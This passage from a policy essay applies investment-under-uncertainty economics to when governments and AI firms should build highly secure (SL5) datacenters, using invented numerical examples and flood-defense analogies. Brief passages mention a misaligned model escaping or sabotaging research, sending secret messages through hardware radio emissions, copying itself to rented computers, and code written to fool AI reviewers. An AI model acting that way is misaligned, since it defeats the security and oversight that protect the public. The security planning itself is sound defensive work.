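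McDonald and Siegel's 1982 paper illustrates this with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but if the government decides not to build, it can still do so later. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

In the canal example, both kinds of irreversibility favor waiting, because construction would sink money and destroy the wetland. They conflict for a secure datacenter, because building it sinks money but leaving it unbuilt risks a theft that can't be undone. Pindyck's later work on environmental policy describes the same conflict. Companies can't resell pollution-control equipment, which favors delay, but pollution that builds up may do lasting damage, which favors acting early.

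Both irreversibilities appear in the rule for starting. The sunk cost makes *E* large. A builder who could resell an unneeded facility for its full price would gain little from another year of evidence, because a mistake would cost almost nothing. The permanence of the harm increases *H*. If the developer could recall a stolen model, the theft would do less damage, and the builder could more safely wait.

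Whether to wait therefore depends on how large a supposedly irreversible cost or harm is, and how much of it is permanent. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. But a builder might put ordinary chips and office space to other uses, so much of a secure datacenter's cost may be recoverable if the security turns out to be unnecessary. Radio shielding and restrictive networks are harder to reuse, so the case for waiting is strongest for these specialized parts and weaker for land, power and standard equipment.

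The risk of permanent harm is a reason to start building only to the extent that the facility would prevent that harm. If a theft is most likely in the next two years, a datacenter that opens in five years cannot stop it, however severe the theft would be. In that case, the irreversibility of the harm is a reason to choose protection that can be in place sooner.

### Where the theory becomes unreliable

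A safety planner doesn't have the numbers these formulas need. Pindyck's main method assumes that investors can buy some combination of assets whose price moves exactly with the project's value. That works for a copper mine because copper has a market price, but no asset rises and falls with the value of preventing a model theft. Without such an asset, a planner can still calculate a threshold, but Pindyck points out that no theory then gives the correct discount rate.

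Majd and Pindyck warn that even an ordinary company may be unable to estimate a project's value, its volatility or the cost of delay accurately, and these are harder still for a safety planner to estimate. A facility's value also changes less smoothly than the basic formula assumes, and may jump when one model gains a dangerous ability. So the threshold of 2, or 3.7, shouldn't be read as a safety margin that any facility has to meet.

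The marginal rule avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use volatility or a market price. But it requires *q* and *H*, and experts disagree about both by large factors. The rule is most useful when it gives the same answer across all plausible values. Otherwise, it at least identifies which number people are arguing about.

Economists have tried to include disputed probabilities in the theory itself. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers an investor who doesn't trust any single forecast and plans for the worst plausible one. The investment pays a single lump sum after a lag. Take a project that costs $100 million, with Delaney's example values for growth, volatility and discounting. The ordinary forecast has the payoff growing by 10 percent a year, and the worst plausible forecast has it shrinking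 by 10 percent. The investor should start when the payoff reaches these values:

| | No lag | Eight-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts the ordinary forecast | $235 million | $106 million |
| Investor plans for the worst forecast | $116 million | $258 million |

When there is no lag, an investor who distrusts the forecast invests earlier, because a pessimist sees little to gain by waiting. A lag also leads to earlier investment if the investor trusts the forecast, because the payoff should grow during construction. But an investor who distrusts the forecast and also faces a lag invests later, because they expect the payoff to decline for eight years before they receive it.

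This can't be applied directly to safety planning, because it isn't obvious which forecast is the worst. For Delaney's investor, the worst forecast is that the project turns out to be worth little. For a society facing a dangerous technology, it may be that the need comes early and the loss is huge, which would make the facility more valuable. But if the need comes before the facility could open, there is no reason to build it under that forecast. Planning for the worst can therefore favor either starting early or waiting. A later section describes other methods for finding plans that do tolerably well under many forecasts.

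People also often call a project an option when it isn't one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2004 warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a decision made in steps is a real option only if the investor has a credible right to the next step, faces a limited loss, and still has a genuine decision to make later. A government that announces a pilot site but has already promised jobs at the full-scale one meets none of these conditions very well.

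People who have the right to stop a project may not use it. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive to protect their reputations. Many finally quit when a shock hits the whole industry, because quitting then no longer singles them out. If officials behave the same way, starting early is riskier than it appears in the calculations that assume free abandonment.

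The right to start later may be just as doubtful. Pindyck's companies have options to invest later because they own something, such as a patent, land or technical knowledge, that makes the investment possible. A government with no site, power connection, tested design or vetted staff has a much weaker option.

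## What does the decision look like with numbers?

In the example below, preparing to build comes out ahead of both building immediately and waiting for a signal, but only because preparation cuts the remaining work to two years, exactly as long as the warning. Slightly less warning or a short construction delay would reverse the result.

All numbers in this example are invented. A government can build a facility that takes four years and costs 10 units, perhaps billions of dollars. The facility prevents a loss worth *B* if it is open when the need arises, but is worth nothing if it opens late. A signal comes two years before the need.

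| When the need arises | Probability | When the signal comes |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20% | Right after the government chooses a plan |
| Year 5 | 30% | Year 3 |
| Year 12 | 30% | Year 10 |
| Never | 20% | Never |

### Three plans

Suppose the government builds now. The facility opens in year 4, in time for a need in year 5 or year 12, which together have a 60 percent chance. By year 12 it is out of date and needs a refit costing 5. The expected cost is 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5, so building now is worthwhile if 0.6 × *B* is more than 11.5, which means *B* must exceed about 19.2.

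A government that waits for the signal would always open the facility two years late, in year 4, 7 or 14 instead of year 2, 5 or 12. If it sees that it is too late and doesn't build, it spends nothing, but it also gains nothing, however large *B* is.

The third plan is to prepare. The government spends 1 on two years of design, site work and vetting, which cuts the remaining lead time to two years. It then has to keep the staff, permits and designs current, so it pays 0.2 a year from the start until the signal comes, or for 25 years if none does. It pays the other 9 only if the signal comes in year 3 or year 10. The expected cost is

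1 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25) = 1 + 5.4 + 1.78 = 8.18.

This plan is also on time in 60 percent of cases, so it is worthwhile if *B* exceeds about 13.6.

Preparing costs 3.32 less than building now. It avoids the refit and avoids spending 9 on a facility that would open too late or never be needed. Upkeep offsets about a third of those savings. If upkeep cost more than about 0.57 a year, nearly three times the assumed figure, building now would be cheaper.

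The results are break-even values because *B* is the number people are least likely to agree on. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging public spending, calls these "switching values" and tells officials to calculate them. An official who thinks the loss would be about 15 should prepare but not build, and one who thinks it would be 10 should do neither. At 100, both plans are easily worth their cost, and the choice between them depends on how reliable they are.

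The government could also start building a year from now. By then it would know whether the need would come in year 2 and, if so, could avoid wasting 10. The expected cost falls to 9.5, which is still more than that of preparing. The facility would open in year 5, with no time to spare.

### How much warning is enough?

If the warning time is four years and nothing else changes, a government that waits can build the whole facility after the signal. It spends 10 in the year-5 and year-12 cases and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 6. In the year-2 case the signal is already visible, but the government doesn't build because only two years are left. With one year of warning, even a prepared government finishes a year late.

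| Warning time | Wait | Prepare | Build now | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | On time in 60% of cases, costs 6 | On time in 60%, costs 7.94 | On time in 60%, costs 11.5 | Wait, if *B* exceeds 10 |
| 2 years | Always late | On time in 60%, costs 8.18 | On time in 60%, costs 11.5 | Prepare, if *B* exceeds 13.6 |
| 1 year | Always late | Always late | On time in 60%, costs 11.5 | Build now, if *B* exceeds 19.2 |

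A plan that relies on a signal works only if

remaining lead time ≤ warning time.

In the example, preparation that falls short of this is wasted. If the government spent 1 and cut the remaining lead time only to three years, it would still be a year late every time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches a similar result for companies adopting AI: a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

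*Customer-Order Information, Leadtimes, and Inventories* finds the same relation between warning and lead time in inventory management. When customers tell a supplier in advance what they will need, the notice improves the supplier's performance in exactly the way that slow restocking harms it. An extra year of warning is therefore worth about as much as cutting a year from construction, and a planner can choose whichever is cheaper.

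Flood planners use the comparison to find the last safe date for a decision. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch government's Delta Programme decides when to strengthen its flood defenses and water supply. Planners subtract the lead time from the date when existing defenses would stop being good enough. The result is called the decision node, and a signal is useful only if it arrives before then. For a need in year 5, the decision node is year 1 without preparation and year 3 with it.

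More preparation can make up for a shorter warning, but the preparation may cost nearly as much as building. Suppose a government with one year of warning could spend 4 in advance and 0.5 a year on upkeep, with 6 more to spend and one year of work left after the signal. It would be on time in the same 60 percent of cases, but at an expected cost of 12.45, compared with 11.5 for building now. A company that wants to switch on SL5 within months of a signal could face the same problem.

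In Kokotajlo's figures, a doubling of coding speed comes 21 months before the automated coder, which is close to the two-year warning. On that schedule, a prepared government with two years of work left would finish three months late.

Warning time can also shrink after a government has come to depend on it. Australia's plan to expand its armed forces on warning was a real case of the prepare plan. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) reports that a 2016 government paper implied no major attack was likely for 20 years. Four years later, the government dropped even its assumption of ten years' warning. In the example, if warning falls from four years to two, waiting goes from the best plan to a useless one.

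### What a different forecast changes

In the next table, the warning time is two years again and the forecast varies instead. The last two columns give the value that *B* must exceed.

| Chance of need in year 2 / 5 / 12 / never | Median | Build now | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 30 / 20% (original) | Between years 5 and 12 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| 20 / 50 / 10 / 20% | Year 5 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
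| 20 / 10 / 50 / 20% | Year 12 | 20.8 | 14.1 |
| 60 / 15 / 15 / 10% | Year 2 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 70% | Never | 52.5 | 32.8 |

Moving the median from year 5 to year 12 hardly changes the break-even values. In every row, preparing is cheaper than building now, and waiting is useless. A seven-year disagreement about the median should therefore not change which plan people choose, but a one-year disagreement about the warning may, even if they share a forecast.

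The forecast still affects whether the facility is worth having. If the need will probably never come, *B* has to be much larger, because the government pays for years of upkeep and rarely benefits. If the need will probably come in year 2, building now looks like an especially poor choice, because the government commits the full 10 before it learns that the facility will be late. The marginal rule from the previous section also depends on the forecast.

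*Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) offers some support for this emphasis on lead time. It models an electricity company whose demand grows by an average of 300 megawatts a year. In the model, the time needed to build a plant affected how much capacity the company should order much more than uncertainty about demand did. The model is only a partial parallel because it has no single date by which the capacity is needed.

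### Missed signals and false alarms

So far the signal has always come, and the government has always acted on it. Suppose instead that it fails with probability *q*, and the government builds only after the need has arisen. The prepare plan then loses 0.6 × *q* × *B* on average. Since preparing saves 3.32, building now is better once

*q* × *B* > 3.32 / 0.6 ≈ 5.5.

If *B* is 100, a 5.5 percent chance of failure is enough to make relying on a signal the worse choice, and if *B* is 50, it takes 11 percent. A government that missed the signal and never built would save the construction money, which raises the first figure to about 6 percent. Higher stakes therefore require a more reliable signal.

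A failure rate of 5.5 percent would be hard to achieve. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners should not count on an unmistakable warning. Leaders may also see a signal and do nothing. Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks surprise attacks succeed mainly because leaders don't believe their intelligence or are slow to act on it. Leaders often hesitate because a military response could make the crisis worse.

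That fear applies less to a datacenter, but AI milestones have been ignored too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single one of these events dramatically changed policy. It expresses doubt that "trip wires" can trigger a response automatically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more hopeful and suggests agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Such an agreement could reduce *q*, but only if the government also set the money aside.

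The opposite error, a false alarm, costs far less here. At worst, it leads a prepared government to spend 9 on a facility it never needs, or to build so early that it must pay 5 for a refit in year 12. Weighted by their probabilities, these outlays add at most 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.3 to the expected cost, while a missed signal adds 60 when *B* is 100. The government should therefore accept up to 18 extra percentage points of false alarms to remove one point of missed signals.

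Haasnoot and colleagues give similar advice for flood defenses. They normally want reliable evidence before a large investment, but they would accept a weak signal if the work takes 20 to 30 years and the danger of being late is too great. They also think weak signals justify preparation. But a government can tolerate only so many false alarms, because officials who have responded to several may ignore the next one.

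### Overruns

The prepare plan has no margin for delay because the remaining work takes two years and there are only two years to do it. If a contractor finishes three months late, the facility is useless. The build-now plan has one spare year if the facility is needed in year 5 and eight if it is needed in year 12.

If all work takes 25 percent longer than planned, a facility started now opens in year 5, just in time, but a prepared government needs two and a half years after the signal and is always late. If the work takes 50 percent longer, a facility started now opens in year 6 and is ready only for the year-12 case, so *B* would have to exceed about 38.

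HM Treasury tells officials to assume that early estimates are too optimistic, and to raise both costs and durations to correct for this. In the example, higher costs favor preparing, while longer durations favor building now. If construction and preparation cost 50 percent more, with upkeep and the refit unchanged, building now requires a *B* of 27.5 and preparing a *B* of 19. The increase affects preparing less because the government often avoids paying for construction. But a delay after the signal has the same effect as a missed signal, so when *B* is 100, the 5.5 percent limit applies to the combined chance of either happening.

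Few builders could promise a 95 percent chance of finishing on time. For a high-stakes facility, preparing with no margin is therefore probably worse than building now, even though it looks cheaper in the first calculation. The government could add a margin by doing more work in advance. This extra work could add up to 3.3 to the expected cost before building now became the cheaper plan.

### When a late facility still helps

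The assumption that a late facility is worthless is too harsh for a test site, which would still be useful for later models.

Suppose a facility that opens two years late is still worth its construction cost, but the delay causes a loss of *D*. The government then builds whenever the need arises, including in the year-2 case, where all three plans deliver the facility in year 4. The expected cost is 8 for waiting, 9.98 for preparing and still 11.5 for building now.

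Preparing costs 1.98 more than waiting and avoids a two-year delay in 60 percent of cases. It is worth the extra money if the loss from that delay, *D*, exceeds 1.98 / 0.6 = 3.3. If the loss is 1 for each year without a test site, *D* is 2 and the government should wait. If the loss is 5 a year, *D* is 10 and the government should prepare.

### Discounting

Discounting gives less weight to later costs and benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year after inflation for short-term proposals. Suppose the government pays for preparation or a full build today, pays the remaining 9 when the signal comes, and pays for any refit in year 10. At that rate, *B* must exceed 24.5 for building now and 14.8 for preparing.

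Discounting makes both plans look worse because the government spends money years before it prevents any loss. It hurts building now more, since that plan requires all the money at the start. When *B* is 100, the chance that preparing fails must now exceed about 9.7 percent, rather than 5.5 percent, before building now is better. This strengthens the case for preparing, but not enough to make up for an unreliable signal or a tight construction schedule.

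### The year-2 case

None of the three plans is ready in year 2. When *B* is 100, this leaves an expected loss of 20, twice the price of the facility. A quick measure that prevented a quarter of that loss would be worth up to 5.

Some of this work is deciding who would respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers today. Officials would then ask who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. An exercise like this costs little and can expose gaps that a government could close within two years.

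A smaller facility that is faster to build could also help. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (Dahlgren and Leung, 2015) compares large, custom-built plants with small, mass-produced units that companies can install sooner but must replace sooner. It uses a model to find the price at which the small units become competitive.

In the example, a facility that could be built in two years without any preparation would be ready on time even if the need arose in year 2. The government would start building only after the signal, so it would pay for the facility in 80 percent of cases. With *B* at 100, this facility would be a better choice than the prepare plan at any price up to about 35, three and a half times the price of the slow facility. At the same price of 10, it would have to prevent only about three-quarters as much harm as the slow facility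 to be the better choice. But it would have no margin for delay either, and if the need arose in year 2, the government would have to start work immediately.

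## How can a plan keep the choice open without building everything now?

A plan can keep the choice open by paying early for the parts that take years, such as power, shielded rooms, chip security and vetted staff, while leaving most of the chips and software until later. Each later step needs a trigger, a date or measurement chosen in advance for starting the work. For AI, triggers work best when only about six months of work remain, because capability grows too fast to predict reliably much further ahead.

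### What six-month activation would require

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of choosing to. Until then, a company could train models in the same buildings under ordinary security. When it switched on SL5, the company would cut the site's outside connections, bring every copy of the weights inside, require escorts for unvetted staff, and allow only approved software near the weights.

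The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues implies that the company would need most of the following beforehand:

| What the company needs | Why six months is too short | What keeps it ready |
|---|---|---|
| A site with enough power for the largest training run | Grid connections and power plants can take years | Using the power for ordinary work |
| Shielded rooms and protected cable routes | They are part of the structure | Guards and regular inspections |
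| Chips with the right security features | Designers must include the features before tapeout | Buying the same features in each new generation |
| Staff vetted at the top level | Interviews and checks take time, and may need new legal powers | Repeating the screening every 13 months |
| Trusted suppliers | Security terms must reach subcontractors before they make the parts | Continuing checks |
| A tested way of working | Researchers have to learn to work within the data limits | Regular drills |

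Staying ready has ongoing costs on top of the initial expense. For example, a company with 500 people vetted at the top level would have to rescreen about 460 of them every year.

Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to hold an SL5 site ready. For a rough comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model of commercial datacenters to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the site's life. If a year of standing idle costs about as much, three idle years would cost more than $1.5 billion, so a company would have a strong reason to use the site for ordinary work in the meantime.

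But ordinary use creates a security problem. If thousands of contractors had passed through a building, the company would have to search it for hidden devices and altered equipment before trusting it with its most sensitive models. That search could take up much of the six months. It may be cheaper to guard the most sensitive rooms strictly from the day they open, while the rest of the site runs normally.

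### What Nevo's three steps would teach

Nevo proposes that the American government begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototypes, and only then build full-scale SL5 sites.

The study would examine whether existing buildings could be converted, what a new one would need, who has the legal authority to build and run it, and how it would operate. This would reduce the risk of discovering halfway through construction that the site is unsuitable or that an agency lacks the necessary legal authority. A study costs little compared with construction, and its findings would still be useful if the government later chose a smaller facility.

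The prototypes would run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers would learn whether the security technologies work together, and staff would get practice before working at a larger site. The full-scale site would then lose less time to training staff and fixing design faults. The prototypes could also do sensitive work for government clients, so they would be useful even if nobody built the full-scale sites. RAND's design for highly secure facilities that run models suits this step well.

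But a prototype that only runs models cannot show whether researchers can train them under SL5 restrictions, which is probably the most important open question about the full-scale site. A small training enclave, with perhaps a few hundred chips, could test the daily work of signing code, moving data and fixing faults. It could show early whether the restrictions make research impractical, though it would not reveal every problem of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

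Nevo would start full-scale construction after successful prototyping. Doing every step in sequence could be slow. If the study took one year, the prototype two and construction four, the site would open in year 7. If the government secured land, power and chip features during the first three years, and that cut construction to two years, the site would open in year 5. The government would risk losing that early spending, but it could still decide against construction, the most expensive part.

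Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, like the US government's emergency oil reserve. This would work best for parts that age more slowly than AI chips, such as shielding and some network equipment.

### When a pilot is better than building or waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the economic model of companies adopting AI, compares three choices. A company can deploy a full system now, run a small pilot, or wait. The model has two periods. In each, a working system earns

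surplus = value of the task × the company's skill × quality of the available AI.

A company that deploys AI now earns money at once, but its system captures only a share of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but improves the company's skill. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing from it. In the second period, a company that piloted or waited sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that would be profitable.

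In the main numerical example, AI quality is 1 today and averages 1.8 in the second period. If a system built now would capture 20 percent of the improvement, deploying loses 0.098, waiting gains 0.014 and the pilot gains 0.117. If it would capture 80 percent, deploying gains 0.358 and is the best choice. Deploying and the pilot break even at a share of about 48 percent, which rises to about 73 percent if expected quality is 2.4. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay the full system, because the company has more to gain from being ready for the later technology.

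More uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, because the company can still decline to deploy if progress disappoints. That uncertainty doesn't change the expected value of deploying now. A pilot is also more attractive when it can teach the company what it needs to know, but lessons that come only from running a full system favor deploying now.

These are theoretical results with invented inputs, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* discloses that its author works at a firm that invests in AI. The advice about what makes a good pilot probably carries over to public safety facilities. For example, a prototype datacenter is worth more if people learn skills from it that remain useful with different chips. The model also supports deciding in advance which results would lead to a full system and which would end the project, since a pilot without such a rule can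 become a permanent expense.

The conclusion that faster progress favors delay applies less well to a government, which may need four more years to deploy, whereas the company in the model can deploy instantly in the second period. Faster progress also makes a safety facility necessary sooner. An extension of the model allows for this kind of problem by penalizing the company for entering the market late. In the example with a 20 percent share, deploying now becomes better than piloting once the penalty for delay exceeds 0.215, provided waiting is penalized at least as much. For a government, the penalty would be the harm done while the facility was missing, which could be much larger than the benefit of a better design.

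### Planning without agreed probabilities

Economists call a situation deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model for estimating them. Robust decision making, developed largely at RAND, is a method for such cases. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails badly, change the plan to prevent that failure, and test it again.

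One way to compare the results is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The next table uses invented figures that combine money spent and harm suffered.

| Plan | Needed in 5 years | Needed in 15 years | Never needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Build in stages | 27 | 12 | 3 | 17 |
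| Wait | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Build in stages, with more early work | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary staged plan does badly in the first future because the facility opens a year late. Spending 3 more on early work fixes this, and the improved plan is never more than 6 worse than the best choice. It is not the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, but a group that disagrees about AI timelines might still accept it.

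Choosing which futures to include still takes judgment. Without the five-year case, waiting would have no regret and would look like the best plan. RAND's forecasting review advises planners to include difficult and inconvenient scenarios, since preparing for these often helps in easier ones too.

### How London plans for a rising river

In a related method called adaptive pathways, planners map out several sequences of actions, begin with steps that fit most of them, and choose among the remaining sequences as evidence arrives. As in the Dutch flood program, they must make each decision early enough for new protection to be ready before the existing protection would fail.

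The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods. Its most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in use since 1983. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, gives the thresholds in the next table. Builders must finish each piece of work before conditions reach its threshold. An "extreme level" is a water level, measured from the British reference point for heights, that has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year.

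| Work | Threshold | Date in the 2012 plan | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | Extreme level at Southend passes 5.24 meters | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's upgrade or replacement | One lead time before the new system must be ready | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new system working | Extreme level at the barrier passes 6.5 meters | 2070 | 2070 |

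The agency in charge checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. It monitors the sea, the condition of the defenses, and the number of people and buildings at risk. It also safeguards land that future defenses would need until 2035, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*. Protecting the land costs far less than building on it and keeps other development from blocking those defenses.

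The first full review moved several dates even though the sea was rising about as fast as expected. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the barrier decision was brought forward by ten years, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The time set aside for planning the downstream work also grew from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planners of AI facilities should therefore review their estimates of construction and vetting times as regularly as they review AI timelines.

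Waiting also improved the choice of design. The 2012 plan favored two options for the barrier, but the review found that all the options had become much closer in cost and benefit. Officials kept them all open and promised to reassess them by 2030.

The barrier's upstream threshold shows why planners need more than one indicator. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea levels gave no reason to change the 2070 date, but that more frequent closures pointed to earlier work upstream. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, cites unnamed officials who think heavy use has worn out the barrier faster than expected. It may now need replacing between 2050 and 2060, and could be closing 50 times a year by 2035.

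If that forecast is right, the upstream threshold will be reached 15 years before the work is due. The Environment Agency can delay this by closing the barrier less often. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary* says the agency plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, which would prolong the barrier's life. An AI developer could similarly gain time by keeping a dangerous model off most of its computers until a secure site opened.

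Critics think even London's plan waits too long. Cloke, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, points out that the existing barrier came 31 years after the disastrous flood of 1953. Counting back 31 years from 2070 gives 2039, close to the planned decision date. But if London needs the new system by 2050, the same calculation gives 2019. The 31 years may overstate the lead time because they start with the flood rather than the decision to build, but they include political delays that construction schedules often leave out.

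### Would triggers work for AI?

London's planners face a slow change and have a long record of it. According to ZSL, a conservation charity, monitoring of water levels in the tidal Thames began in 1911, and the level in central London has risen by an average of 5 millimeters a year since 1993. If extreme levels rose at that pace and the work took 30 years, the trigger would have to be 15 centimeters below the threshold, or 30 centimeters if they rose twice as fast.

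AI capability tends to grow by doubling, so the same method gives much less stable answers. If a project's remaining lead time is *L* months and capability doubles every *d* months, then

trigger level = threshold ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose a secure datacenter must be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The next table shows the task length at which work on the datacenter would have to start, using Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time and METR's longer-run average of seven months.

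| Remaining lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | About half an hour | About 17 hours |
| 6 months | About 700 hours | About 1,100 hours |

With four years of work left, the two growth rates give triggers that differ by a factor of 35, and AI passed the lower one by 2025. A government that wants to be ready at the threshold and considers the faster rate plausible should therefore treat the slow work as already due. If early preparation leaves only six months of work, the triggers differ by a factor of about 1.6. Early preparation thus brings the opening date forward and also makes the trigger more reliable, because errors in the growth rate have less time to build up.

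*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests revising plans that assume long timelines when AI either completes software projects that take several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If "several weeks" means three weeks, or 120 hours of work, AI would reach the 2,000-hour threshold about 16 months later at the faster rate and 28 months later at the slower one. That is enough time to activate a prepared SL5 site but not to build one from nothing.

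Real progress is also less smooth than in the formula. A new model may pass the trigger and the threshold at the same time, or a company may use it internally for months before outsiders can test it. A safety margin helps with small jumps but can't cover every possible jump.

A single benchmark would probably also stop being useful as a trigger before a four-year plan ended. RAND's forecasting review finds that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A better trigger is an ability, such as completing a month-long research project, with an independent body replacing the tests for it as they become too easy. The review recommends keeping some tests secret and combining several imperfect indicators.

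RAND's review recommends that AI companies develop standard ways to measure how much AI speeds up their research, but notes that they may hesitate to share results that could help competitors or attract regulators. A public trigger based on this measure would therefore probably need a reporting requirement, or at least an agreement among the leading companies.

### What would make a trigger binding?

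A trigger is only a forecast of what officials will do unless something commits them to act. The draft SL5 standard lets each company choose the capability threshold at which its models need SL5 protection. A company under competitive pressure could raise the threshold as its models approached it. An outside body should at least approve the threshold in advance and decide when a model has crossed it.

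Someone also needs to be responsible for taking the next step. Partners in the Thames plan told the Environment Agency that their roles were unclear, and the 2023 update had to set out who would do what. For an SL5 site, officials could name the person who orders activation, the staff who must report for duty, and the agency that checks the result.

Money and contracts matter more than a public promise. A legislature could approve funds that an agency may spend only when the trigger is reached, and the agency could sign construction or chip contracts that take effect at the same time. Under the strongest arrangement, work would then start automatically unless a named official publicly stopped it and gave reasons. A later legislature could still reverse this, but it would have to act openly instead of failing to decide.

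A fixed date is a useful backup because measurements of AI capabilities may fail. For example, a government could start the next stage when an AI system passes either of two capability tests, or on January 1, 2028, whichever comes first. It should also choose conditions for stopping, such as a prototype that makes research impractical. Otherwise, a plan meant to preserve choice could commit the government to building everything.

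### What if the early facility is the wrong one?

A data center built early may not suit later chips. Suppose a hall supplies 100 megawatts to 1,000 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. If next-generation racks draw 400 kilowatts each, the same power supports only 250. Most of the floor would be empty, and the cables and cooling pipes at each position would be too small. The land and total power supply would still be useful, but the interior would not.

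The threats may change as well. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has no measures specifically for a misaligned AI model that tries to escape or sabotage research, though later versions probably will. It does say that an advanced model might be able to send secret messages by varying the radio signals its hardware gives off. A site designed only to keep human spies out might therefore need more shielding between its own rooms.

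These are good reasons to delay the parts most likely to change. A flexible shell is a building with secured land, power and an outer structure, and room inside for different racks, walls and cooling. It keeps much of the value of building early but leaves some capacity unused. Builders could apply the strictest plausible rules to the structure, which is hard to alter, and wait for better information about the interior.

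Buying chips late suits this design. If chips account for $20 billion of a $30 billion site, the builder can postpone two-thirds of the spending. But suitable chips must be available when the trigger comes, so the builder needs an early agreement with the chipmaker, and perhaps a reserved place in its production schedule.

Retrofitting an existing datacenter commits the least money before the trigger, but it may also be the least dependable choice. IAPS finds that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that security "can't be bolted on later" and that a project to build superintelligence needs a new datacenter. Those claims probably don't hold for every kind of facility, since a small site that only runs models needs less space and power and might fit in a converted building. But retrofitting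 a large training site could mean shutting down a working datacenter just when the company most needs it.

A flexible shell therefore looks like the best way to prepare for secure training, and a retrofit is worth studying for a prototype. Neither protects against every design error. The shell may lose most of its value if security engineers conclude that a training site needs a completely different structure, so the feasibility study should come first.

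### Which steps can AI tools shorten?

AI tools are already shortening some of the software work. RAND's design for secure facilities relies on mathematical proofs, and Nevo wants the government to make these practical for organizations without specialists. AI systems can now write computer-checkable proofs of very difficult mathematics, and the same general approach works for software. AI systems can also find flaws and rewrite old programs. A builder can therefore leave some of this work until later, when it will probably be faster and cheaper.

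People still have to decide what to prove, because a proof that a program follows its specification gives little protection if the specification omits an attack. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could write code or data to fool the AI models that review it. Because of these risks, removing human checks takes longer than the speed of the tools might suggest.

AI can help with chip design, supplier records and the paperwork for background checks, but the steps that follow are slower. A factory still has to make the chips, inspectors have to examine the parts, and investigators have to interview people. Power equipment takes even longer. According to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. AI tools may help a company approve its software within the six-month activation period, but they won't help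 a site open sooner if it is waiting for a turbine.

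## What happened to infrastructure that was built too early?

Four large projects from the past half-century were based on forecasts that proved wrong. Most of what they built was still useful, but the people who had paid for it often saw little of the benefit. Investors lost billions of dollars on the Iridium satellite network and on long-distance fiber, and later owners bought some of these assets for a tiny fraction of their cost. American taxpayers inherited a synthetic gas plant that could not compete. The most successful project was a network for detecting nuclear tests, which has detected every test that North Korea has declared, even though the treaty it serves is still not in force after 30 years.

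### Iridium's satellite phones

In June 1990 the American electronics company Motorola announced Iridium, a satellite network that would let people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. It expected the network to cost $3.5 billion and to be complete by 1996. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000) reports that the planners screened 200,000 people for market research and interviewed 25,000 of them in 42 countries. The planners forecast 1.4 million subscribers in the first year, twice the number the company needed to make a profit.

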